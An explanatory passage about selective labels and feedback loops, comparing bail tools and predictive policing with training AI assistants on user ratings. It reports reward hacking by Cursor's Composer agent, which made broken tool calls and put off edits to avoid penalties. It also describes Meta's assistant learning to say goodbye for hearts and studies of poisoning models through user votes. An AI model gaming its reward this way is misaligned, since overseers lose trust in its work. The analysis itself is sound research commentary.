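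On the real data the two models mostly agreed, which is mildly reassuring. But few calls were near-certain screen-outs, so the comparison covered only a small part of the calls the county never investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that workers investigated only calls to which the decision model had given more than a 90% chance of being screened in, and so that all other calls were safe to ignore. A placement model trained on the investigated calls did badly on the ignored ones, and its results on the investigated calls did not reveal the problem. The researchers had to treat the workers' confident agreement as a label to find it, which is reasonable only if the workers are right.

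### Refusals, delivered responses and later harm

An assistant's refusal is the closest equivalent to detention. Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller is safe and the assistant declines to answer. The user may give the refusal a thumbs-down, but that only rates the refusal. The company doesn't find out whether an answer would have helped a worried parent or hurt somebody in distress.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) models a lender that repeatedly decides whether to accept applicants from a group with an unknown repayment rate. If the lender values future income less than present income, it should be lenient at first, because early outcomes are informative, and stop lending once the record looks bad enough. Its estimate of the repayment rate then stops changing, because there are no new outcomes to correct it. An assistant that has refused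 a type of question since its first version has a similarly fixed estimate, but it never had the lenient phase. For some questions that is sensible, because the company shouldn't risk poisoning someone to learn how often its answers would lead to poisoning.

Different versions of an assistant refuse at different rates, so a company could compare them just as researchers compare strict and lenient judges. Companies have an advantage over courts because they can assign users to versions at random and know exactly how the assignment worked. But if every version refuses a request, the company can't learn from this comparison what would have happened after an answer, just as researchers can't learn how defendants would behave on release if no judge can grant bail for their charges.

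Wei distinguishes selective labels from bandit problems, in which every option reveals something when chosen, but only about itself. The name comes from slot machines, where pulling one lever doesn't show what the other machines would have paid. A judge deciding bail has two options, and one of them, detention, reveals nothing. When the assistant does answer, its situation is more like a bandit problem, because it has a vast number of possible responses and sending one reveals something about that response only.

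Harm after the conversation differs from both, because the company normally doesn't learn of it, whichever response it sent. A man who takes bad advice about his medication may end up in hospital weeks later, and a woman may leave a job because a chatbot encouraged her to. A court records when a released defendant misses a court date, so it can learn about release by releasing people. An AI company can't learn about later harm by sending different responses, comparing versions or reweighting its data, because no response brings the outcome into that data. It would have to look elsewhere, for example by contacting users later.

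### Reweighting the ratings that exist

For delivered responses, a standard correction uses propensities. Suppose a company has ratings from its old assistant and wants to know how well a new one would do. It can count each rating more heavily if the new assistant is more likely than the old one to send that response. The inverse-propensity estimator of the new assistant's average rating is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x_i)} \, r_i$$

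where $x_i$ is the user's prompt, $y_i$ the delivered response, $r_i$ the rating, and $\pi$ the probability that each assistant sends that response to that prompt.

Say the company has 1,000 rated conversations, half about hard questions and half about easy ones. For simplicity, this example assumes that every user gives a rating, though not all real users do. The old assistant gave detailed answers to 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones, and brisk answers to the rest. The company is considering an assistant that always uses one style, so each weight is 1 divided by the old assistant's propensity.

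| Question | Style | Responses sent | Thumbs-up | Weight | Weighted thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Detailed | 400 | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Hard | Brisk | 100 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Easy | Detailed | 100 | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Easy | Brisk | 400 | 320 | 1.25 | 400 |

Brisk answers have a higher approval rate in the raw ratings, 70% against 58% for detailed ones, but only because the old assistant mostly used them for easy questions, where approval is high anyway. Detailed answers do better on both easy and hard questions, and the weighted ratings correctly show this. After weighting, an assistant that is always detailed would get 70% approval and one that is always brisk would get 55%.

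The same weights would not have corrected the estimate for the 1,000 identical bail files. Every defendant had the same recorded 80% chance of release, so each of the 80 observed failures would count 1.25 times. The estimate would be 100 failures in 1,000, which is still 10% when the true rate is 18%. In Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, weights based on recorded features likewise did about as well as no correction.

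This method suits assistants better than judges, who may be swayed by courtroom impressions that aren't recorded. An assistant's choice to give a detailed answer depends only on the text it processed and a random draw, and the company can log both. The company loses some of this advantage if it discards part of that text, such as notes from the assistant's memory.

The method fails for responses that the old assistant never sent. Suppose it had never given detailed answers to easy questions. That row of the table would disappear, and the estimate for an always-detailed assistant would fall from 70% to 25%. The calculation would still run without an error, because no logged response has a propensity of zero, but it would treat detailed answers to the 500 easy questions as if they had earned no approval.

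Very small propensities are almost as bad. If the old assistant gave detailed answers to one easy question in a thousand, the estimate would still come out at 25% about two-thirds of the time. A single thumbs-up for such an answer would count 1,000 times and raise the estimate to 125%. Chang and Wiens make this objection to inverse-propensity weights in medicine, where firm rules about whom to test leave some patients with almost no chance of a label.

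Real responses make the problem much worse, because a company can't sort them neatly into two styles. An assistant writes a response in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new version makes each of 200 tokens 1% more likely, the rating of that response gets a weight of about 7. At 2% per token, the weight is about 52. Ratings from an old assistant are therefore a good guide only to a new one that behaves very similarly.

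### What reward models add

A reward model can fill in the missing ratings because it also scores responses that nobody has received. The old assistant in the earlier example never gave detailed answers to easy questions. A reward model trained on its ratings would have learned that brisk answers get 80% approval on easy questions and that detail adds 20 points on hard ones. It might then predict 100% approval for detailed answers to easy questions. The true figure is 90%, but even with this error, the overall estimate for an always-detailed assistant is 75%, far closer to the correct 70% than the 25% from weighting.

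The reward model got close because detail happened to please both groups. If only 40% of people with easy questions approved of long answers, the model would still predict 100% approval, because none of its data contradicts the pattern from hard questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about risk tools, whose predictions for people with unobserved outcomes are extrapolations that may or may not be right. A reward model also extrapolates whenever it scores a kind of response that people haven't rated.

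Training then makes the errors matter more, because it favours the responses with the highest scores. If 1,000 new kinds of response would each get 60% approval, and a reward model's scores are typically off by 10 points in either direction, the highest score will be about 92% and will go to the response the model overrates most. The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this effect.

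Retraining on users' ratings corrects some of these errors. If the new assistant starts sending an overrated response, users will rate it, and the next reward model can learn that approval is 60% instead of 92%. Users can't correct the score of an underrated response, because the assistant doesn't send it. Similarly, if a bail tool wrongly scores a defendant as dangerous and the judge follows the score, the defendant can't prove it wrong. Over time, the remaining errors will tend to be about good responses that nobody receives. Users also correct only what they can judge, so a response that pleases people but harms them later keeps its high score.

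### Cursor Tab and the suggestions it doesn't show

Cursor's autocomplete system, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Unlike a chatbot, which usually has to reply, Tab can also suggest nothing. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab runs on over 400 million requests a day, and the company retrains it on which suggestions people accept or reject.

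A poor suggestion is a distraction, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

Under a simplified reward, showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing whenever its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated and also takes the suggestion's size into account.

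Wei's lender has a reward of the same form, with $1 - c$ for a repaid loan, $-c$ for a default and 0 for a rejection. In Tab's version, $c$ is 0.25. Wei points out that the true cost of a rejection is unknowable because nobody sees what the applicant would have done, so the model uses a constant. Tab's reward of 0 for showing no suggestion is the same kind of assumption, since it applies whether the hidden suggestion was useless or would have saved the programmer ten minutes.

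The new Tab model shows 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative to the old model, programmers accept about 1% more suggestions in total. That is a good result, and the simplest explanation is that nobody wanted most of the missing suggestions. But the new model might instead write better suggestions and hide some useful ones, and we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

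Hidden suggestions leave more evidence than detained defendants do. The programmer keeps typing, and a company could check whether the code matches what Tab would have suggested. This is an imperfect substitute for knowing whether the programmer would have accepted the suggestion, because people sometimes accept code that differs from what they would have written. But courts can't observe anything similar about what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

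Jackson and colleagues report that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found GitHub Copilot using a different approach. It scored each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped any that scored below 15%. A fixed cut-off like this yields no outcomes for suggestions below it. Cursor's training method relies on some randomness in what the model does, which amounts to a little exploration. At Tab's scale, showing suggestions for one in 10,000 of the requests on which it would normally show none could still produce thousands of outcomes a day.

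Cursor also avoids most of the problems with weighting, because it releases each new version and collects fresh data instead of reweighting the old data. Its training method needs outcomes from the model it is updating, and after each update the existing data come from an older version. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code, on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor measures some outcomes after the exchange. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Code that remains is a better sign of benefit than a thumbs-up, but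 users also keep code with bugs they haven't found.

Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run something in the terminal. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. This seems reasonable, since a malformed command is hardly an informative attempt at the task, but it meant that a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

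Broken calls became more common, even though discarding them didn't reward them, because probabilities have to add up to 1. When training makes real attempts less likely, broken calls become more likely. Suppose that on some very hard task Composer makes a real attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. Real attempts usually fail, so suppose each round of training halves their odds relative to broken calls, which training ignores. Broken calls would make up about 40% of responses after five rounds and about 95% after ten. At five hours a round, ten rounds would take around two days. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever training ignores one kind of failure. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

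In the second case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. This was harder to fix than broken calls because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the company couldn't score every question as a failure. Under Tab's simplified reward, showing a suggestion becomes better than showing none once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in Composer's reward meant the incentive to put off edits never reversed, and editing rates would have fallen steeply. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

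Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of exploit, known as reward hacking, is more likely to be caught when training on real users than in a simulation, because users who are trying to get work done will object, and each exploit becomes a bug report. This argument holds for failures that reach the training data as complaints. But Cursor's pipeline discarded the evidence of the broken calls, so users' objections didn't change the reward.

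Detention hides outcomes, but a typical bail tool doesn't learn to favour it for that reason. Its developers train it to match recorded outcomes, and keeping a defendant in jail doesn't improve the tool's score on that defendant. The judge is more likely to have such an incentive, because a released defendant who commits a serious crime may end up in the newspapers, while nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have behaved well.

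The difference comes from how developers train the tool, so a different training method could remove it. Suppose a county trained a bail tool by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each released defendant who fails and no reward or penalty for detention. The best policy would then be to detain everyone. Adding a reward for each defendant who returns to court, as Wei's formula does for a repaid loan, would remove that incentive. But the county would have to decide how many safe releases are worth one failure, which it can't look up in court records.

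## Who gives the feedback, from crime reports to user ratings

Victims or witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that police hear about, and officers at the scene report only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). For most offences, then, gaps in the data depend more on who doesn't call the police than on where officers patrol. A forecast trained on these reports treats an unreported crime as if it never happened. Ratings of AI assistants have a similar gap, because most users never rate a response. Crime reports and user ratings are both self-selected feedback, meaning they come only from people who chose to give them.

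### Unreported crime in Bogotá

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates crime in Bogotá, Colombia, to see how unequal reporting affects forecasts. The city's chamber of commerce regularly surveys roughly 10,000 randomly selected residents on whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

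The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match each district's victim rate, then deleted crimes at random to match each district's reporting rate. They trained an algorithm similar to PredPol's on about four years of this data. For each of the next 189 days, the algorithm picked the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times. The algorithm picked about the right number of squares in every district when it learned from all crimes, but not when it learned only from reported crimes.

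| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who reported the crime | 13% | 28% |
| Residents who reported a crime | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Hot spots predicted, relative to the true number | 20% | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest victim rate in the city, but Kennedy had more crime reports per resident and got the patrols. In a third district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, a square needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the algorithm to select it.

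The simulated patrols add nothing to the record, so retraining doesn't make the error grow as it would in a runaway loop, but it doesn't correct it either. PredPol's defence was that it used residents' reports and not arrests, which is a much better response to the urn model than to this error.

Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate only partly corrects for underreporting. When Akpinar and colleagues tried it, most districts got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. With a reporting rate of 13%, a square with eight crimes yields about one report on average, but it may yield none or three. Dividing by 0.13 then gives an estimate of 0 or 23 crimes. To do better, the city would need separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

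No one can guess which areas report too little crime. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that people report more when they see the police as legitimate, and that poverty lowers reporting only among men. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, 44% of assaults in which both people were Black were reported, the highest rate of any racial pairing. The Baltimore simulation in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* uses one reporting rate for every neighbourhood, so it doesn't account for such differences. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's records with those of similar areas. An auditor can use a mismatch to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

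### Calls about other people's families

Child-abuse hotlines depend on callers too, but callers usually report someone else. American states require teachers, doctors and other professionals to report suspected abuse, so a family's chance of being reported depends partly on how many of these professionals it meets. A family that relies on public clinics and shelters probably meets more of them than one with a private doctor and a nanny.

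Suppose two equally large groups of families mistreat children equally often, but callers notice and report 30% of cases in one group and 10% in the other. The first group would have three times as many valid calls. A real difference in risk could produce the same totals, so the county can't tell from its call records which explanation is right. The Allegheny County analysis doesn't settle this, because every referral in it began with a call. If a county trained its model to predict further calls, the model would be predicting the behaviour of callers as much as the safety of children.

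### Two ways for ratings to mislead

Users of an AI assistant at least rate their own conversations. But the average rating can be far from the average opinion among users, and whether a company can fix that gap depends on its cause.

In the first example, 5% of users are keen raters who rate 20% of the responses they get, and everyone else rates 1%. Some new style of response pleases 90% of the keen raters and 30% of the others. If the company sends 100,000 such responses, and all users are equally active, it gets these ratings:

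| Users | Responses | Ratings | Positive ratings | Weight | Weighted positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen raters | 5,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 5 | 4,500 |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 950 | 285 | 100 | 28,500 |

Only 33% of users like the style, but 61% of the ratings are positive because keen raters, who make up 5% of users, supply just over half of the ratings. The company can correct for this with inverse-propensity weights, which count each keen rater's vote 5 times and everyone else's 100 times. The weighted total is 33,000 positive votes out of 100,000, which matches the true 33%.

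In the second example, half of all users like the response. Those who like it rate it 2% of the time, and the others 0.5% of the time. From 100,000 responses, the company gets 1,000 positive ratings and 250 negative ones, so 80% are positive. The company might then split users by age, country or how often they rate. If half of each group like the response and those users are four times as likely to rate it as the others, each group's ratings will also be 80% positive, and reweighting the groups won't change the overall figure.

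The assumption that separates the two examples is that ratings are missing at random. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, define this to mean that observed variables fully explain any systematic difference between the people who respond and those who don't. If $X$ is what the company knows about a user, the condition is

$$P(\text{rates} \mid \text{opinion}, X) = P(\text{rates} \mid X)$$

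Everyone must also have some chance of rating. In the first example, keen raters are equally likely to rate a response whether they like or dislike it, so the condition holds once the company knows who the keen raters are. In the second, users' opinions affect whether they rate. The company could correct for that only with a trait that revealed each user's opinion, and it would then have little need for ratings.

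More data doesn't help, because very different populations can produce exactly the same ratings:

| Users who like the response | How often they rate it | How often the others rate it | Positive ratings | Negative ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.31% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1,000 | 250 |

A company can see what share of responses users rate good and what share they rate bad. It can't see what share were actually good, or how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users each are to leave a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulates this problem with 10,232 chatbot responses that GPT-4 had already scored, of which 62.5% were counted as good. The simulated users rated only a small share of them. When only the topic affected whether users rated, weighting the ratings by topic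 gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the raw average was 26%, and weighting raised it only to 38%.

They reached 55% by adding assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate. I would read that result cautiously, if only because the 7% they assumed as the typical rate for satisfied users is also the average rate they built into the simulation.

 

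Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can use any feedback channel to work out how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. But a channel shows only how many thumbs up and thumbs down arrive, not how many satisfied users stayed silent. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave ratings, Morandi and Viswanathan's method was 12.5 points off because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

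The direction of the bias also varies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examines a coding assistant whose users rated about 0.6% of its turns, and their written comments leaned negative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that the people who rate Claude are also self-selected, and their ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. Meta's experiment used a signal that could only be positive.

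### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so on about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on these hearts. The team preferred them to thumbs partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week.

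The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, labelling a message 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%, since a model trained at the natural rate would see very few. Silence therefore counted as a negative label. This gives every message a label, so nothing is missing, but the label no longer records whether the user liked the message. If only people who like a message give it a heart, then

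$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{likes it}) \times P(\text{heart} \mid \text{likes it})$$

and the reward model learns only the product. Suppose 90% of users like a correct spreadsheet formula, and one in 2,000 of those gives it a heart. Suppose 40% like a gushing farewell, and one in 200 of those gives it a heart. The formula earns 45 hearts per 100,000 messages and the farewell earns 200, so training favours the farewell.

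The reward model predicted users' heart reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions in live tests. But it distinguished poorly between true and false answers, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant with different weights on the heart reward. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, which were scored by separate reward models trained on annotators' judgements. In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

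| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

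Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for reward models, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response in roughly 56% of comparisons. The moderate version's drop of 0.07 points means they would prefer it in about 52%. So the aggressive version gained one extra heart per 3,600 messages but made responses modestly worse overall by annotators' standards. That looks like a bad trade unless each heart represents many other users who were pleased but didn't send one. Han and colleagues favour the moderate version.

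The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which were also the main sources of heart reactions in the training data. The assistant's general tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. People who came for company therefore influenced the assistant's personality far more than people who looked up a tax rule and left without reacting.

The rise in "bye" has a similar cause. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training then made the assistant say goodbye more often, though an early goodbye doesn't make a conversation more enjoyable. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish.

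But the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. The aggressive version produced about 21,000 extra goodbyes per million messages. Even if each was still twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, they would account for only about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to measure than the number of goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but leave that for future work.

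### Whether users represent users better than annotators do

Han and colleagues make a serious argument for training on heart reactions from users. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, while real users have their own goals, circumstances and values. A company that trains only on annotators' choices learns to satisfy annotators instead of the people who use the product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists as an open question whether preferences collected from professional workforces transfer to users.

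Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, also call user feedback "potentially more representative", but that depends on who gives it. They examined 32 generative AI products that ask for feedback and found that the controls were often hard to find or unclearly worded. If only experienced users can find a feedback button, the feedback will reflect only their opinions. They also cite a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries in which average scores hid the preferences of minority groups.

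Han and colleagues are right that annotators can't stand in for the public, though they rate every response they are given. Users are the right people to judge the responses, but in Meta's case they reacted to only one message in a thousand, and the paper's results suggest that those who give hearts don't represent the public either.

### Praise for bad answers and corrections for one person

Companies could learn from what users write next instead of relying on feedback buttons. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such comments in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Feedback was common in longer conversations, but most of it was negative. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. In one collection, many of these users were deliberately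 trying to break the model's safety rules. A company that rewarded every praised response would be training its model partly on these users' feedback.

Liu, Zhang and Choi also used the content of complaints to write better responses for training. This helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that user feedback is useful and the evaluations are at fault. They asked models to revise flawed responses with and without the user's comment. In real conversations, the comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only one of two revisions had fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing them often chose the wrong one.

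The figures from real conversations are shaky because another AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's. The evidence is stronger for responses that the researchers damaged on purpose, where human and AI verdicts mostly matched. On those responses, comments raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%, but the judge choosing between revisions still picked the correct one only 55% of the time when just one was correct.

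Even accurate feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on that correction would make everyone's recipes more likely to be vegan. A model used to sort the real comments classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to all users with the same question.

### Deliberate poisoning

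Some people may rate responses to change the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with no special access could plant false claims or insecure coding habits in a model through prompts and votes alone. In one experiment, a small open model was trained on 2,000 examples, 10% of them malicious. It then chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before training.

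The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With false financial news, adding 100 malicious examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% without poisoning to 73%. By contrast, an earlier attack described in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) needed at least 5% of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings do little to cancel the malicious ones because most ordinary ratings are about other things. If so, a popular assistant's millions of ratings protect it less than one might expect on topics that hardly anyone rates.

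The attack was much weaker when the model answered freely. The model rarely repeated the invented facts or false news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the planted claim. Insecure code was the exception and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial assistants, and had none of the filters that companies may apply.

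Weighting can make poisoning easier. In the first worked example, a vote counts 100 times if the person seldom rates and 5 times if they rate often. An attacker with many accounts that seldom rate would therefore have 20 times as much influence per vote as an attacker with one account that rates often.

### Asking users at random

Bogotá's chamber of commerce learned about unreported crime by surveying randomly selected residents. An AI company can likewise pick responses at random and ask users to rate them. This stops the users most eager to give ratings from dominating the feedback, and it makes it more laborious to corrupt the training data with dishonest ratings. If the company asks about one response in 1,000 and trains only on those ratings, an attacker needs about 100,000 responses to submit 100 ratings.

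But people can ignore the question. Suppose 15% of those asked give a rating, and 80% of the ratings are positive. If nothing is known about the other 85%, the share of those asked who like the response could be anywhere from 12% to 97%. If 90% answered, the range would be 72% to 82%. Response rates inside products can be far lower than 15%. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports one of around 0.6%.

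Random assignment of users to versions doesn't solve this either. Yildiz and colleagues at Google simulated a test of two versions that users liked equally. 15% of users answered the survey for one version and 9% for the other, and the raw results showed a false difference of 7 percentage points. One statistical correction removed nearly all of that difference when it used the true causes of responding, but left an error of about 3 points when it used only rough measures of those causes.

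How and when a company asks for feedback can also affect the ratings it gets. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that pop-ups may annoy people into giving bad ratings, while a passive button attracts mainly very positive or very negative ones. Microsoft's *Request explicit feedback on selected system outputs* adds that how a company chooses when to ask can introduce bias. For example, if it asks only after five minutes of use, it gets no ratings from people who gave up after one minute.

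Recommender operators have tried combining surveys with a correction for who answers them. *USM* (2024) describes a system that places short surveys in a feed and trains a second model to predict who will submit one. The improvements in live tests were small. In another survey, the rate at which users reported inappropriate content fell by 3.5%, and the rate for sexual content fell by 1.4%.

A company might do better by paying a small random sample of users enough that almost all of them answer. In the second worked example, it would learn that 50% of users like the response, although 80% of voluntary ratings are positive. It could then calculate that satisfied users are four times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, and use that ratio to correct later ratings without paying anyone. But the ratio will vary by kind of response, since people give hearts to goodbyes more readily than to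 formulas. The company would have to measure it separately for each kind, much as Bogotá would need a survey for every square on the map.

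## When a decision changes the outcome it is judged by

Even if every user rated every response, the ratings could mislead a company, because the assistant may have influenced them. A bank can be misled in the same way. Suppose a loan applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting at an ordinary interest rate and a 16% chance at a high one. The bank's model predicts a 16% risk, so the bank charges the high rate, and 16% of such applicants default. The prediction looks perfect, but the bank helped make it true by charging the high rate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to introduce performativity, the influence of a deployed model on the outcomes it predicts or is judged by.

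With selective labels, the outcome is missing. Here the bank sees the outcome of every loan, but its own decision has changed that outcome. Making more loans at the high rate would only confirm the 16%. To find out about the 10%, the bank would have to offer some of these applicants the ordinary rate.

A prediction can also defeat itself. If a traffic app recommends an empty road to everyone, the road fills up.

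### What detention and patrols do to the record

*The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, 2018) used the random assignment of judges to estimate detention's effects on defendants. Detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and it reduced formal employment. It had no net effect on future crime, but it may still have changed people's behaviour, since they couldn't commit crimes outside jail while detained and might have committed more after they got out.

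The extra convictions matter for retraining because a defendant's file usually lists them. Suppose two people are equally risky. A strict judge detains one, who then pleads guilty, while a lenient judge releases the other, who is acquitted. If both are arrested again, a bail tool that counts past convictions will give the first person a higher risk score because the judge's decision to detain them led to a conviction.

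Patrols can change the crime rate itself. *Hot spots policing and crime reduction*, a systematic review, found that focused police work in high-crime places prevents crime and doesn't seem to push it into the surrounding area. Braga and Weisburd (2020) write that there is little disagreement that the effect exists. Its size is less clear, though the review described the average as "small".

Patrols add some offences to the record by discovering them, as in the urn model, and keep others off it by preventing them, which the urn model leaves out. Prevention probably matters more for burglary, and discovery for drug crime.

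When patrols prevent burglaries, a good forecast of what would happen without them can look too high. Suppose an area would have 10 burglaries a month without patrols, and patrols prevent one burglary for every five in the forecast. A forecast of 10 leads to 8 burglaries. If the department retrains its model on that month alone, the next forecast is 8, so it sends fewer patrols and 8.4 burglaries occur. The forecast after that leads to 8.32, and both the forecasts and the burglary counts soon settle at about 8.33. By then the forecasts are accurate, but a department that took 8.33 to be the number of burglaries without patrols would conclude that its patrols achieve nothing.

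### When retraining settles down

The burglary forecasts settled because patrols had only a modest effect. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss, a measure of its error on an example $z$. Each round of retraining picks the model that does best on the data the last one produced:

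$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)} \, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the furthest the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Retraining settles when the model's influence on the data is small relative to the curvature of the loss. When the loss is sharply curved, a shift in the data moves the best model only a little, so the next shift is smaller. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that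 factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

When predictions influence outcomes too strongly or too abruptly, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. They also show that if the loss isn't strongly convex, meaning curved by at least some fixed amount everywhere, retraining can alternate like this however weak the influence is.

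The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover assistants, because the loss of a large neural network doesn't have the required curvature in its parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without the curvature condition by changing the assumption about how the data respond to the model. To rely on this result, a company would need to check that its users respond in the assumed way. Retraining may still converge without a guarantee.

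### A stable model can be a bad one

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces. Another model might produce different data and have a lower loss on them. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest loss after deployment performatively optimal, and they illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one case, the model predicts heads with probability $0.5 + \theta$, and the true probability is $0.5 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both set to 0.2, the two models are:

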